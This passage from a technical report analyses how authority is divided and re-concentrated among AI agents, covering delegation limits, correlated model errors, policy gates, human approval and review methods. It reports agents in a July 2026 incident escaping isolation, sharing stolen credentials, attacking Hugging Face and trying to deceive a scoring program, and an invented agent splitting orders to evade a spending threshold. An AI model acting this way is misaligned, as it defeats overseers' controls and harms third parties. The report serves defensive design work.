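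The design also requires two people to sign any change that gives agents more freedom, but either of them can impose a restriction immediately. This makes it easy to stop a dangerous agent, although one person could also halt work that the company needs.

Goujon has not built the system, so all the figures for speed and cost are targets or assumptions. The target for authorising an action is under 500 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases. That is too slow for some uses, such as industrial processes, for which the target is 50 milliseconds. For those uses, layer 6 would approve a limited class of actions in advance and the enforcement point would check each action locally, so layer 6 would no longer examine them individually. In Goujon's central estimate for a company with 500 IT components, the system costs about €450,000 a year, with 60 per cent going to human governance and 7 per cent to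 running the models.

### Delegated authority in SARC

When agents delegate work to other agents, a design also needs a rule for how much authority passes down the chain. Besanson uses the same intersection rule as Tallam's architecture, under which an agent may do only what every member of the chain may do.

Suppose a manager asks an orchestrator to pay some bills, and the orchestrator passes the job to a worker. Their individual limits are as follows.

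| Member of the chain | Largest payment | Permitted suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | £10,000 | Approved suppliers |
| Orchestrator | £5,000 | Any supplier |
| Worker | £20,000 | UK suppliers |

The worker may make only payments that all three may make, which means up to £5,000 to approved suppliers in the UK. Adding another agent to the chain could reduce this authority but never increase it. If no payment satisfies every limit, the task stops.

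The tool that makes the payment must enforce the combined limit. If it checks only the worker's own credential, the worker can pay £18,000 to a UK supplier, even though neither the manager nor the orchestrator could make that payment.

An agent might also avoid a prohibition by giving the job to another agent that isn't bound by it, which Besanson calls "constraint laundering". SARC therefore passes prohibitions down the chain too. If the worker lacks the information to apply a prohibition, the nearest agent above it that has the information must apply it. For example, if the manager forbids payments to suppliers in a dispute and only the orchestrator has the list of disputes, the orchestrator must check the list before it assigns the payment.

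The intersection rule limits authority but does not divide it, because once the worker has the job, it can still make a payment within the £5,000 limit on its own. SARC has a separate setting for actions that need several parties' consent. Under "all-of", every relevant party must authorise the action, so each has a veto. Under "any-of", one party is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception. The default is all-of because an any-of rule that nobody deliberately chose could let actions through with approvals missing.

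### Two permitted payments that are harmful together

The intersection rule applies to each chain separately, so it can miss harm that two workers cause together. Suppose the orchestrator has a £5,000 limit and tries to pay a supplier £8,000. It tells worker A to pay £4,000 and worker B to pay the other £4,000. Each payment is within the limit for its own chain, so both go through.

Adjusting the workers' individual permissions does not solve this. The company wants to allow either worker A's payment *a* or worker B's payment *b*, but not both. A list of permitted payments that includes both *a* and *b* allows the pair, and a list that excludes either one blocks a payment that would be acceptable on its own. The check has to account for what the other worker has already done.

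SARC can cover this with an additional rule on total spending. In Besanson's simulation, the rule slowed further purchases once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The number of times spending exceeded the threshold fell from about 937 to 99 per 1,000 orders. Besanson attributes the improvement to the slowdown itself and expects other systems with the same response to do about as well. Because this check comes after each order, it can't prevent the order that first crosses the threshold. For payments that are hard to reverse, a shared service would have to reserve the money before a worker pays. Otherwise two workers could check at the same time and both find the budget unspent.

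A spending total will not catch every harmful combination. Suppose worker A may register new suppliers and worker B may pay registered suppliers up to £5,000. If worker A registers a fraudster, worker B can send the fraudster £900 without either worker exceeding its authority. Besanson's simulation included human review of first-time suppliers, which could catch this case, but only because someone had anticipated the risk. Reviewers can look for similar pairs by asking whether one worker can change a fact that another worker's permission depends on, as worker A does here by deciding who counts as a registered supplier.

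These controls need human reviewers as well as software. In the simulation, reviewers received about 160 cases per 1,000 orders, which would take about 16 hours at the assumed six minutes each. Besanson at first assumed that every check worked perfectly, and no forbidden order went ahead. When he made the checks miss 10 per cent of violations and enforcement fail 5 per cent of the time, about 3.7 forbidden orders per 1,000 went ahead, compared with 26.8 when checks ran only afterwards. The simulation had one purchasing agent, so it did not test the delegation rule.

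### Drexler's case for services in place of one agent

The designs so far divide authority within one organisation's software. Eric Drexler has argued for dividing it in AI systems far more capable than today's. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that people develop "comprehensive AI services" instead of a single general agent. The argument has five main premises:

1. AI can speed up AI research without any system that rewrites itself, because developers can automate the tasks of research one at a time.
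2. A collection of services can be as general as a single agent, because developing new services is itself a service. If no existing service can do a job, a development service can build one that does.
3. A service can be extremely capable and still have a narrow task. A translation system might use deep knowledge of history and chemistry, for example, and do nothing except translate the text it receives.
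4. Boundaries between services help people keep control. Developers can limit each service's information and resources, test it before release and have services check one another.
5. A single agent that could transform itself would add little that services could not provide, so developers have little reason to take the risk of building one.

If all five hold, people can have the benefits of very advanced AI without giving one system broad goals and the power to pursue them. Drexler acknowledges that the same services could still help malicious people or make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and wants more research on how to prevent a group of services from starting to behave like such an agent.

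The fifth premise looks weaker now that many companies build general-purpose agents with broad sets of tools. This shows strong demand for putting many abilities under one agent's control, although these agents are not the self-transforming systems Drexler had in mind.

### Open agencies

Drexler later adapted the argument to large language models. In an "open agency", different AI systems propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out and monitor the results. *Role Architectures*, a companion article, adds that people choose between the plans, and AI systems help them compare and understand the options.

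Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several models propose designs, and others estimate costs and look for hazards. The managers choose a design, and other agents order equipment in stages within a fixed budget. Separate monitoring systems compare the results with the plan, and the managers can revise the plan before approving the next stage.

The case for this arrangement also has five premises:

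1. A model can produce plans without having goals of its own. It generates many possibilities in response to a prompt, and people or other systems discard most of them.
2. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, so the planner has to write it down in a form that evaluators can also inspect. They can reject a plan that the planner explains poorly.
3. If the evaluators are diverse and independent, a bad plan has to get past several of them.
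4. Small steps, deadlines and budgets limit the damage from any one mistake.
5. People can make good choices with the help of these evaluations.

Drexler concludes that models that usually do what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes could still do important work safely. An open agency is slower than a single agent, and he accepts that one agent may be better for narrow tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving. He thinks the case for open agencies is strongest in long projects, such as developing a drug, which already involve separate planning, management and auditing.

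Drexler notes that one highly capable model could fill all the roles, and *Role Architectures* suggests that similar roles may need only different prompts. This keeps costs down but undermines the premise that the evaluators are independent. As with the single model in the backup system, different prompts do not create separate powers unless the runtime enforces the separation.

The premise that models have no goals of their own also has limits. *Role Architectures* acknowledges that a language model can easily play the part of a deceptive or power-seeking agent. It recommends giving each model a short, self-contained task with no memory of earlier tasks, and making any lasting memory readable so people can audit it. Many current agents keep memories between sessions, so they lack part of this protection.

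### The objection that one part contains the whole problem

In an online discussion of a related proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, a commenter posting as Nate objected that Drexler's plan avoids the central problem without solving it. According to the objection, splitting AI into services may lose what makes intelligence powerful, leaving the separate systems too weak to matter. Otherwise, one of the services will have enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem.

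Soares calls one of those hard parts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities become much more general but its alignment does not carry over as well, so safeguards that worked before may fail. If that happened inside one service, the people and programs around it would face a far more capable system than the one they had tested.

A reply in defence of Drexler's services model argues that the services could all be superintelligent and the system could still be safe, because collusion among them would be fragile under conditions that developers could easily create. One service might then form a harmful plan, but it would need help from others to carry it out.

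A defender of the Open Agency Architecture gave a different reply. In that proposal, one part does have great general ability and uses it to solve engineering problems. People would give it a formal specification of the result they want, and software would mathematically check its solution against the specification. The defender conceded that this avoids rather than solves the problem of building a system humanity could safely defer to forever, and called the plan a compromise for a world with little time and incomplete theory.

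Another participant objected that this makes the central problem sound harder than it is. The problem is to build a system that can gain whatever new understanding a major task requires without killing people. The defender answered that the task would rely mostly on known science and new ideas would come mainly from the engineering stage, where the specification applies.

Nate thinks developers cannot combine great ability with a narrow, well-controlled task. Drexler's defender thinks a system can include a highly capable part without taking on the whole alignment problem, because the other parts can constrain what that part does. The defender of the Open Agency Architecture agrees with Nate that one part must be highly capable, but thinks a formal specification can control it for a limited task.

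If the other parts cannot recognise a harmful plan from a system more capable than they are, people may formally choose the plan while the proposer has real authority over the result. A formal specification helps only if someone can define the harm precisely. A payment limit can be defined precisely, and a simple program can enforce it however capable the model that proposes the payment. Harm is much harder to define for a factory design, where the managers have to judge whether the evaluators have found every serious hazard.

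## How divided authority becomes concentrated again

Drexler's case for open agencies assumes that the evaluators are diverse and independent, and every design that divides authority relies on a similar assumption. A list of decisive sets shows which components must agree before a backup can be deleted, but not whether one mistake could make them all agree, whether one of them controls the information the others receive, or whether the list is still accurate six months after launch. If any of these problems exists, a deletion designed to require two components may in practice require only one.

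### Several failures with one cause

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason. Reliability engineers estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which they developed in the 1970s for nuclear plants. Suppose each of *n* components fails with probability *p*, and a share β of each component's failures is common to all of them. The probability that all *n* fail together is then about

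β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)*ⁿ*.

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers *n* separate failures that happen to coincide. If a "failure" means approving a harmful deletion, and three checkers must all approve, then *p* = 0.05 and β = 0.2 give

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)³ ≈ 0.0101.

Independent checkers would all fail with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125, about 80 times lower. The table shows how many harmful deletions would go ahead per million proposed.

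| Checkers who must all approve | Independent errors | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 4,756 | 11,600 |
| 3 | 125 | 2,607 | 10,064 |
| 4 | 6 | 2,505 | 10,003 |

Adding more checkers does not remove the first term. With three checkers and β = 0.2, adding a fourth prevents less than 1 per cent of the remaining harmful deletions, while reducing β to 0.05 instead prevents about three quarters of them.

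Shared errors also worsen the trade-off in strict voting rules. In the earlier example of three voters, requiring all three approvals let through 0.1 per cent of harmful deletions and blocked 27.1 per cent of useful ones. If all three voters share a fifth of each kind of mistake, the same rule lets through 2.1 per cent of harmful deletions and still blocks about 24 per cent of useful ones.

Programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran every program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. At least two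 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight did on a couple of inputs, far more than expected from independent errors. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes, and some inputs were harder for everyone.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Reid and colleagues call the corresponding problem among AI agents "monoculture collapse". Agents built on the same or similar models tend to have the same blind spots, so one unusual input can cause all of them to fail, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. In their example, a fraud detection system has five agents with different jobs, all fine-tuned from one model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misreads, and all five agents let the transactions through until human auditors notice.

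Engineers who buy models from different companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against a third if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, so changing supplier removes little of the overlap.

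Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Reviewers therefore can't conclude that models are independent just because they come from different suppliers.

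Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each pair whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

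*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member alone on 71.8 per cent, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

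Kohli's figures also show a weakness of the beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause affects every component or none. The nine judges were all wrong at once on 5.1 per cent of items, and each was wrong on about 32 per cent on average, which implies a β of about 0.16. With that value, the model predicts that the majority would be wrong on at most 13 per cent of items, but the majority was wrong on 28 per cent. Many mistakes were shared by several judges but not all nine, so engineers who rely on a majority vote need to measure how often the majority is wrong.

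The sentence pairs were a hard test because a third were drawn from those people disagreed on most. Errors might overlap less on plain facts, such as whether a project has closed. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same panel compared pairs of answers, and models' errors overlap similarly in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, although that range comes from earlier research on other people.

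*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) concludes that consulting all three models is only marginally more informative than consulting one, which matters to a company choosing checkers.

Giving models better evidence may help more than using different models. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, altered the numbers in one set of true statements and the names in another. Three small models judged the statements from memory. All three accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent when a number was wrong, and 18 times as often when a name was wrong. When the models also received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false statement.

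That was a best case, because every reference was reliable and relevant. With references from an ordinary keyword search, false acceptances still fell, but the models also rejected more true statements. The experiment nonetheless suggests that, for permanent deletions, engineers should have unanimous approvals checked against records as well. Many systems send a case for further checking only when the checkers disagree, which misses every error they share.

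An independent check also needs enough power to change the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with the result of a separate verification procedure. When at least five judges agreed, the replacement never changed the decision, because four of the original votes still made a majority. In the main test, only 199 of the panel's 569 errors occurred when fewer than five judges agreed. A program that looks up the list of court cases should therefore have a veto over deletions, since it would usually be outvoted as one of seven voters.

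### Agents that follow one another

Agents can also fail together because they influence one another, even if they run on different models. Reid and colleagues call this "conformity bias". One agent makes a mistaken claim, a second repeats it, and each repetition makes the group look more certain, although no agent has good grounds for it. Confident wording makes this worse, as does the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. In one example, a consulting firm asks a panel of agents for a marketing plan. An early speaker argues for social media campaigns, the others agree, and the plan leaves out the trade shows that would have suited the product better.

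Conformity gives the first voter more authority than the design does. Suppose three peers vote on each deletion, two approvals are enough, and the second and third voters can see the earlier votes. If they usually follow the first voter, that voter can cause a deletion alone.

Engineers can prevent this by collecting each agent's judgement before any agent sees another's. Reid and colleagues also warn that conformity is more likely when no agent has the job of challenging the others' claims. Discussion is still worth keeping, since peers who debated had the highest overall success rate in the earlier comparison of arrangements. The runtime can store each agent's vote before and after the discussion. If a proposal moves from two refusals to three approvals, an engineer can then find which argument changed the result and check whether it was true.

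### A gate that depends on another component's facts

A policy gate can apply its rules correctly and still let another component make the decision. Suppose the checker in the backup system approves a deletion if the project register lists the project as closed. If the worker can write to the register, it can mark a live project as closed, propose deleting the folder and receive approval. This reduces the decisive set from {worker, checker} to {worker}.

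Moving the register to a third agent, the registrar, doesn't necessarily help. The worker normally proposes deleting the folders of closed projects, and the checker normally approves those proposals, so a single false entry by the registrar would lead to a proposal, an approval and a deletion. Under NASA's rule that components operate normally unless they are the fault in question, {registrar} is a decisive set, even though the registrar has no formal authority over deletions. Reviewers will miss this set if their fault tree includes only the components that propose, approve and execute.

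In AAM/5C, Goujon relies on intact components to attest to, or vouch for, the information that the deciding layer uses. Attestation usually takes the form of a digital signature, which shows which component sent a record and that nobody has altered it since. A signature cannot show that the record was true, because a registrar with a valid key can sign a false closing date.

For permanent deletions, the gate could require two records that come from different sources and that the worker cannot change, such as the register entry and the final invoice in the finance system. If the finance system copies closing dates from the register, both records depend on the register, and a single false entry there will still get through. Requiring a second record also means the gate will refuse more legitimate deletions, because either record may be late or missing.

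Timing can also affect what a gate allows. If the gate checks the list of court cases in the morning and the deletion runs in the evening, a case that arrives at noon won't stop the deletion. The program that holds the storage key should therefore check the list again immediately before it deletes anything.

### Control that moves from the runtime into the model

Developers can also concentrate authority gradually by letting the model make decisions that ordinary code used to make, such as when to stop, when to retry and which tool to use. For example, a developer might train a model on long tasks that require it to recover from errors and choose between tools. Once the model does this well, the runtime's retry limits and routing rules begin to look unnecessary.

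Training alone doesn't remove those rules. As *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out, the boundary between model and runtime depends on where the controls operate when the agent runs, and any training method can leave that boundary in place. Authority moves back to the model when engineers delete a rule, loosen it, or let the model make the decision instead.

Suppose the runtime stops the task and alerts a person whenever the storage service refuses a deletion. Engineers find that most refusals come from brief network faults, so they change the runtime to return every refusal to the model as an ordinary error. A model that has learned to work around errors may then look for another way to free the space, such as setting an expiry rule. The storage service still refuses the same commands, but a refusal no longer ends the attempt.

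The engineers can no longer check the rule by reading code, and the model's written reasoning is a poor substitute. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that such reasoning may be a plausible story composed after the fact. The paper also notes that a clumsy interface can hide a model's abilities, so that a seemingly minor fix to the runtime greatly increases what the model can do. For example, an agent may have left expiry rules alone only because the tool's description was confusing. A clearer description could then give it a new way to delete backups with no change to its permissions.

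Letting the model take over some of these functions can be useful. A fixed limit of three retries, for example, can end a job that the model would have finished on the fourth. The model can sensibly manage retries and routing for reversible work while the runtime keeps the final decision on consequential actions. In the backup system, the runtime could distinguish network faults from refusals, and a refusal would block every route to deleting that folder until a person cleared the refusal. Engineers should treat removing any such rule as a change of authority that needs its own design review.

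### Isolation that existed only in the design

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked another company. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated computing environment, but they all fetched software packages from one internal service that did not separate its users' activity. Agents found traces of one another there and began leaving messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that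 hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and were trying to learn how to deceive the program that would score their work.

On the design's own terms, each agent had only the access that came with its own task. If *K*₁, *K*₂, …, *Kₘ* are the sets of things that *m* isolated agents can do, agent 1 can do only what is in *K*₁. Once agents share what they find, each of them may be able to do anything in

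*K*₁ ∪ *K*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Kₘ*.

In the incident, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face and posted them, making them available to every agent that read the message. Sharing credentials this way widens the other agents' authority, whereas under the intersection rule delegation can only narrow an agent's authority.

Leaders also emerged without anyone appointing them. One agent had the same task as the agent that started the main message board, but it had a much larger remaining budget and received its predecessor's notes. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to about a half. Other agents led the attack itself, which suggests that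 agents became leaders by having the budget, the information or the latest breakthrough. This was one uncontrolled incident, and only an experiment that varied those advantages could show which of them mattered most.

Command explains only part of the coordination. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program, while only 25 had a direct assignment or were following a division of labour. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model. Similar agents facing similar problems could therefore reach the same plan with little persuasion, as one would expect in a monoculture.

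The agents developed their own safeguards, with uneven results. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to protect shared work, and METR found cases in which this worked reasonably well. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. A veto works only if its holder has time to use it, so a consequential action should need explicit approval, with silence counting as refusal. Some agents later began signing their messages to prevent impersonation, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

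OpenAI had an earlier chance to restore the separation. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package service, which erased the messages agents had left there. It also worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access. But agents needed only ordinary access to leave messages, and they were communicating through the new copy by 8 July. To isolate agents, engineers have to identify every service that one agent can write to and another can read, including caches, logs and package stores, and then give each agent its own copy or remove its ability to write.

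The incident also bears on the claim, made in defence of Drexler's services model, that collusion among AI systems would be fragile. These agents cooperated without prior arrangement, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the group's work. Giving copies of one model separate tasks therefore doesn't ensure that they will compete. The incident is weaker evidence about services that run on different models, can't leave messages and start each task without a memory, as Drexler recommends.

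Some details are uncertain. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI set the scope and could redact confidential material, and the agents' records were too long for people to read in full. The setting was unusual because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards against hacking to run the test. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain part of the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover this.

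### Approval that becomes routine

Human approval is a common answer to all these problems, but the approver can gradually stop deciding. Suppose one deletion request in 500 is harmful. Someone who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.8 per cent of the time, and has an 82 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 requests. Until something goes wrong, this person's record looks the same as a careful approver's, and the careful approver gets little reward for the extra effort.

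In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and beginners monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Most of that research concerned aircraft and industrial systems, but a manager who approves deletions between meetings is in much the same position.

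The investigation of the July incident shows how the volume of material can overwhelm even people who are looking for deception. The investigators used AI agents to read the records, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges that its staff had to defer substantially to the agents and missed some of their errors for a time. One agent, for example, left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the perspective of the agents whose records they were reading. The staff had the final say, but much of what they knew came from a model that may have shared a blind spot with the agents it was studying.

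Engineers can make approval more meaningful by having a policy gate settle routine cases, so that people review only the few that need judgement. At six minutes per case, the time assumed in Besanson's purchasing simulation, one person can examine 80 cases in an eight-hour day. If 200 arrive, the design should hold the rest until the next day or bring in more approvers, because otherwise each case gets less than two and a half minutes. The approval screen should show the original register entry and the folder's contents as well as the agent's explanation. It can also require the approver to enter a fact from the original record, such as the closing date, to ensure at least that somebody has opened it.

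These measures slow work down, and for reversible actions the delay may do more harm than the mistakes they prevent. It is then better to drop the approval step and rely on the ability to undo the action, since an approval that nobody has time to consider offers no protection.

### Exceptions that outlast their reasons

Authority can also spread through a series of sensible exceptions. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, one agent tries to keep a retailer's shelves full and another tries to limit spending on stock. When the spending agent delays orders, the inventory agent marks every order as "critical" to force immediate processing, so the emergency route becomes the normal one. The spending agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders over $10,000, but the inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999, which makes the threshold ineffective.

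People can produce the same result without any agent trying to get around a rule. When the backup system launched, every permanent deletion of a recent backup needed the checker's approval. The table lists three exceptions that engineers might add over the following year.

| Problem | Exception | Who can now delete a recent backup alone |
|---|---|---|
| The checker breaks down for a morning and work piles up | If the checker doesn't answer within a minute, deletions go ahead | The worker, whenever the checker is down |
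| The drive fills up on a Sunday | The engineer on call gets an emergency account that bypasses the checker | The engineer on call, and any agent that can read the account's password |
| Approval delays the removal of test data | Folders labelled "test" need no approval | The maintenance agent, if it can also apply the label |

Each exception solved a real problem, and none changed the main rule in the design document. The first exception also gave attackers a reason to overload the checker, because doing so leaves the worker with sole authority.

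The number of exceptions in force depends on how often engineers grant them and how long each one lasts. If engineers grant three a month with no expiry date, 36 are in force after a year. If each expires after 30 days unless someone renews it, about three are in force at any time. Renewing an exception should require the same approval as changing the rules, and the person who benefits from the exception should not be able to renew it.

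Emergency overrides should be narrower than they usually are. A company may want any engineer on call to be able to stop an agent immediately, since an unnecessary stop usually does limited damage. An override that causes permanent deletion is much more dangerous, and few emergencies require one. On the Sunday when the drive filled up, an emergency account that could move backups to cheaper storage, but not delete them, would have freed the space just as well.

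## Methods for examining authority in a design review

Diagrams of the approval process may omit an emergency account that bypasses the checker, or the worker's access to the project register. Reviewers therefore need a procedure that looks for such access even when nobody suspects it. The six steps below draw on established methods from software and safety engineering. Their order is this report's own synthesis rather than a published standard, and nobody has measured how many faults it finds.

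### Six steps

| Step | Documents that answer it | Test that checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the consequential actions | A list of losses the company wants to avoid; the permission list of every outside service | Try each permitted operation on a copy of the service |
| 2. For each action, record who proposes, selects, vetoes, executes and can change the rules | Component diagram, prompts, permission rules, list of credentials, list of people and agents who can edit the configuration | Follow several real requests through the logs |
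| 3. List the decisive sets | A fault tree for each action | Make some components attempt the action while the others refuse |
| 4. Look for shared models, data, credentials and administrators | An inventory with a row for each component | Give every component the same false record or difficult case |
| 5. Ask what happens when a gate is unavailable | Settings for timeouts, retries and errors | Switch the gate off, slow it down and make it return nonsense |
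| 6. Set the conditions that would reopen the review | A list of triggers, with an owner for each | Make a harmless change of each kind and see whether the release process stops it |

For step 1, reviewers should compile two lists of actions and compare them. The first starts from the losses, and the second starts from the operations that each outside service permits. The second list includes actions that nobody thought of. For example, if a storage account also lets its holder change the encryption keys, an agent could make every backup unreadable without deleting any.

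Step 2 produces a table with a row for each action and a column for each power. Hu's study of 70 agent projects is a good model for filling it in. Its record for each project lists the file paths that support an entry, anything ambiguous, and which parts of the code somebody read. With the same details, reviewers can tell which entries somebody has checked and which only repeat the design document. Reviewers should leave a cell blank if nobody knows the answer, because a blank under "change the rules" is itself a finding.

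The inventory in step 4 needs a column for each thing that components might share. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' base models, the data and objectives used to fine-tune them, and their prompts. Reviewers of authority should add data sources, credentials and administrators. If all members of a decisive set share an entry in any column, whoever controls the shared item belongs in the fault tree as a component. Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how similar the agents' answers are, but warn that agents can look more diverse than they are because they express the same idea in different words. For approvals, comparing the decisions is simpler.

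Step 5 has several tests because a gate can fail by giving no answer, answering late, returning something the runtime can't read, or approving everything. The decisive sets may differ in each case. For example, a runtime that refuses deletions when the checker times out might still treat an unreadable reply as approval if different code handles that failure.

Step 6 depends on triggers that somebody will notice. New models, tools and credentials are obvious ones. Rewording a prompt is a less obvious one. Reid and colleagues argue that it effectively creates a different agent, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Other triggers come from daily operation. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, recommend tracking the number and age of exceptions to permissions, and the number of changes agents submit compared with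 the number people can review. A company might reopen the review when any exception is more than 30 days old or the number of approvals per reviewer doubles.

### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) to find risks in a software design before a company commits substantial resources to it. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) describes nine steps in four phases. In the first phase, the participants hear about the method, the business goals and the architecture. In the second, they identify the main design approaches, break broad qualities such as "availability" down into specific scenarios, and analyse the approaches against the most important ones. In the third, a larger group proposes more scenarios and votes on which to examine, and the participants repeat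 the analysis with those. The last phase presents the results.

A scenario combines an event with a response that somebody can observe or measure. One for the backup system might read: "The checker goes down for an hour while 40 deletions are waiting. No recent backup is deleted without approval, and the company still erases every file the law requires it to erase that day."

Scenarios help participants find sensitivity points, which are parameters that strongly affect some measurable quality, and tradeoff points, which affect two or more qualities in different ways. In Kazman and colleagues' example of a tradeoff point, increasing the speed of a communication channel raises its throughput but lowers its reliability. In the backup system, the time the runtime waits for the checker before letting a deletion through is a tradeoff point, because a longer wait means fewer unapproved deletions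 but more delay.

ATAM is useful because it brings together the people burdened by divided authority and the people who want its protection. If the legal department cannot accept a day's delay and the security team cannot accept unapproved deletions, they discover the conflict before anyone writes the code. They may then agree on a second checker.

But participants analyse only the scenarios that somebody proposes, and a vote can drop one that is rare and severe. They might overlook, for example, the maintenance agent that can set an expiry rule. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing at least one scenario for each decisive set. They will also have to write their own questions about authority. In 2000, Kazman and colleagues had ready-made guides to performance, modifiability and availability, but were still working on one for security.

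### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems in which harm can occur even when every component works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists its four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

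The first step is to identify losses and the hazards that lead to them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats a hazard as a condition of the whole system rather than a component failure. "The system deletes a backup that the company must keep" is a hazard, while "the checker fails" is only one possible cause. Negating the hazard gives a constraint that the design must enforce.

The control structure is a diagram that shows authority by vertical position, with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. Each controller has a "process model", an internal picture of what it controls, which may be wrong. Drawing the diagram can immediately expose flaws, such as a checker that has to approve deletions without receiving the list of court cases, or two controllers that can send the storage service conflicting commands.

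The handbook warns that an arrow in the diagram means the design includes a way to send a command, but does not guarantee that anything will follow it. The diagram therefore shows formal authority, and reviewers need other evidence to establish who has real authority.

Next, analysts consider how each command could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, which are applied here to the checker's approval of a deletion.

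| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The checker never approves the erasure of stolen personal data that someone uploaded by mistake |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The checker approves the deletion of a live project's backup |
| The command comes too early or too late | The checker approves a folder on Monday, and a colleague adds new files to it on Tuesday before the worker deletes it |
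| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The approval never expires, so the worker uses it again next month |

The same questions apply to people who can change the system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a similar checklist to examine what could go wrong when data scientists modify a product's language models. A reviewer could ask what happens if an engineer installs a new model before updating the checker's rules, or forgets to remove the old model.

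STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Reviewing the scenarios at ten minutes each would take more than 53 hours. A team with less time could restrict the analysis to commands that can lead to a consequential action.

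The method also doesn't list the smallest groups that can act together. The handbook recommends grouping parts to keep diagrams simple, for example by drawing two or three pilots as one "flight crew". If reviewers draw three checkers as one "approval panel", they can no longer see whether one checker or all three must approve. Reviewers should draw each member separately in any group that has a say over a consequential action.

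### STPA and related methods applied to AI

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses its own coding agent. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they worked from published safety frameworks, system cards, research and regulations.

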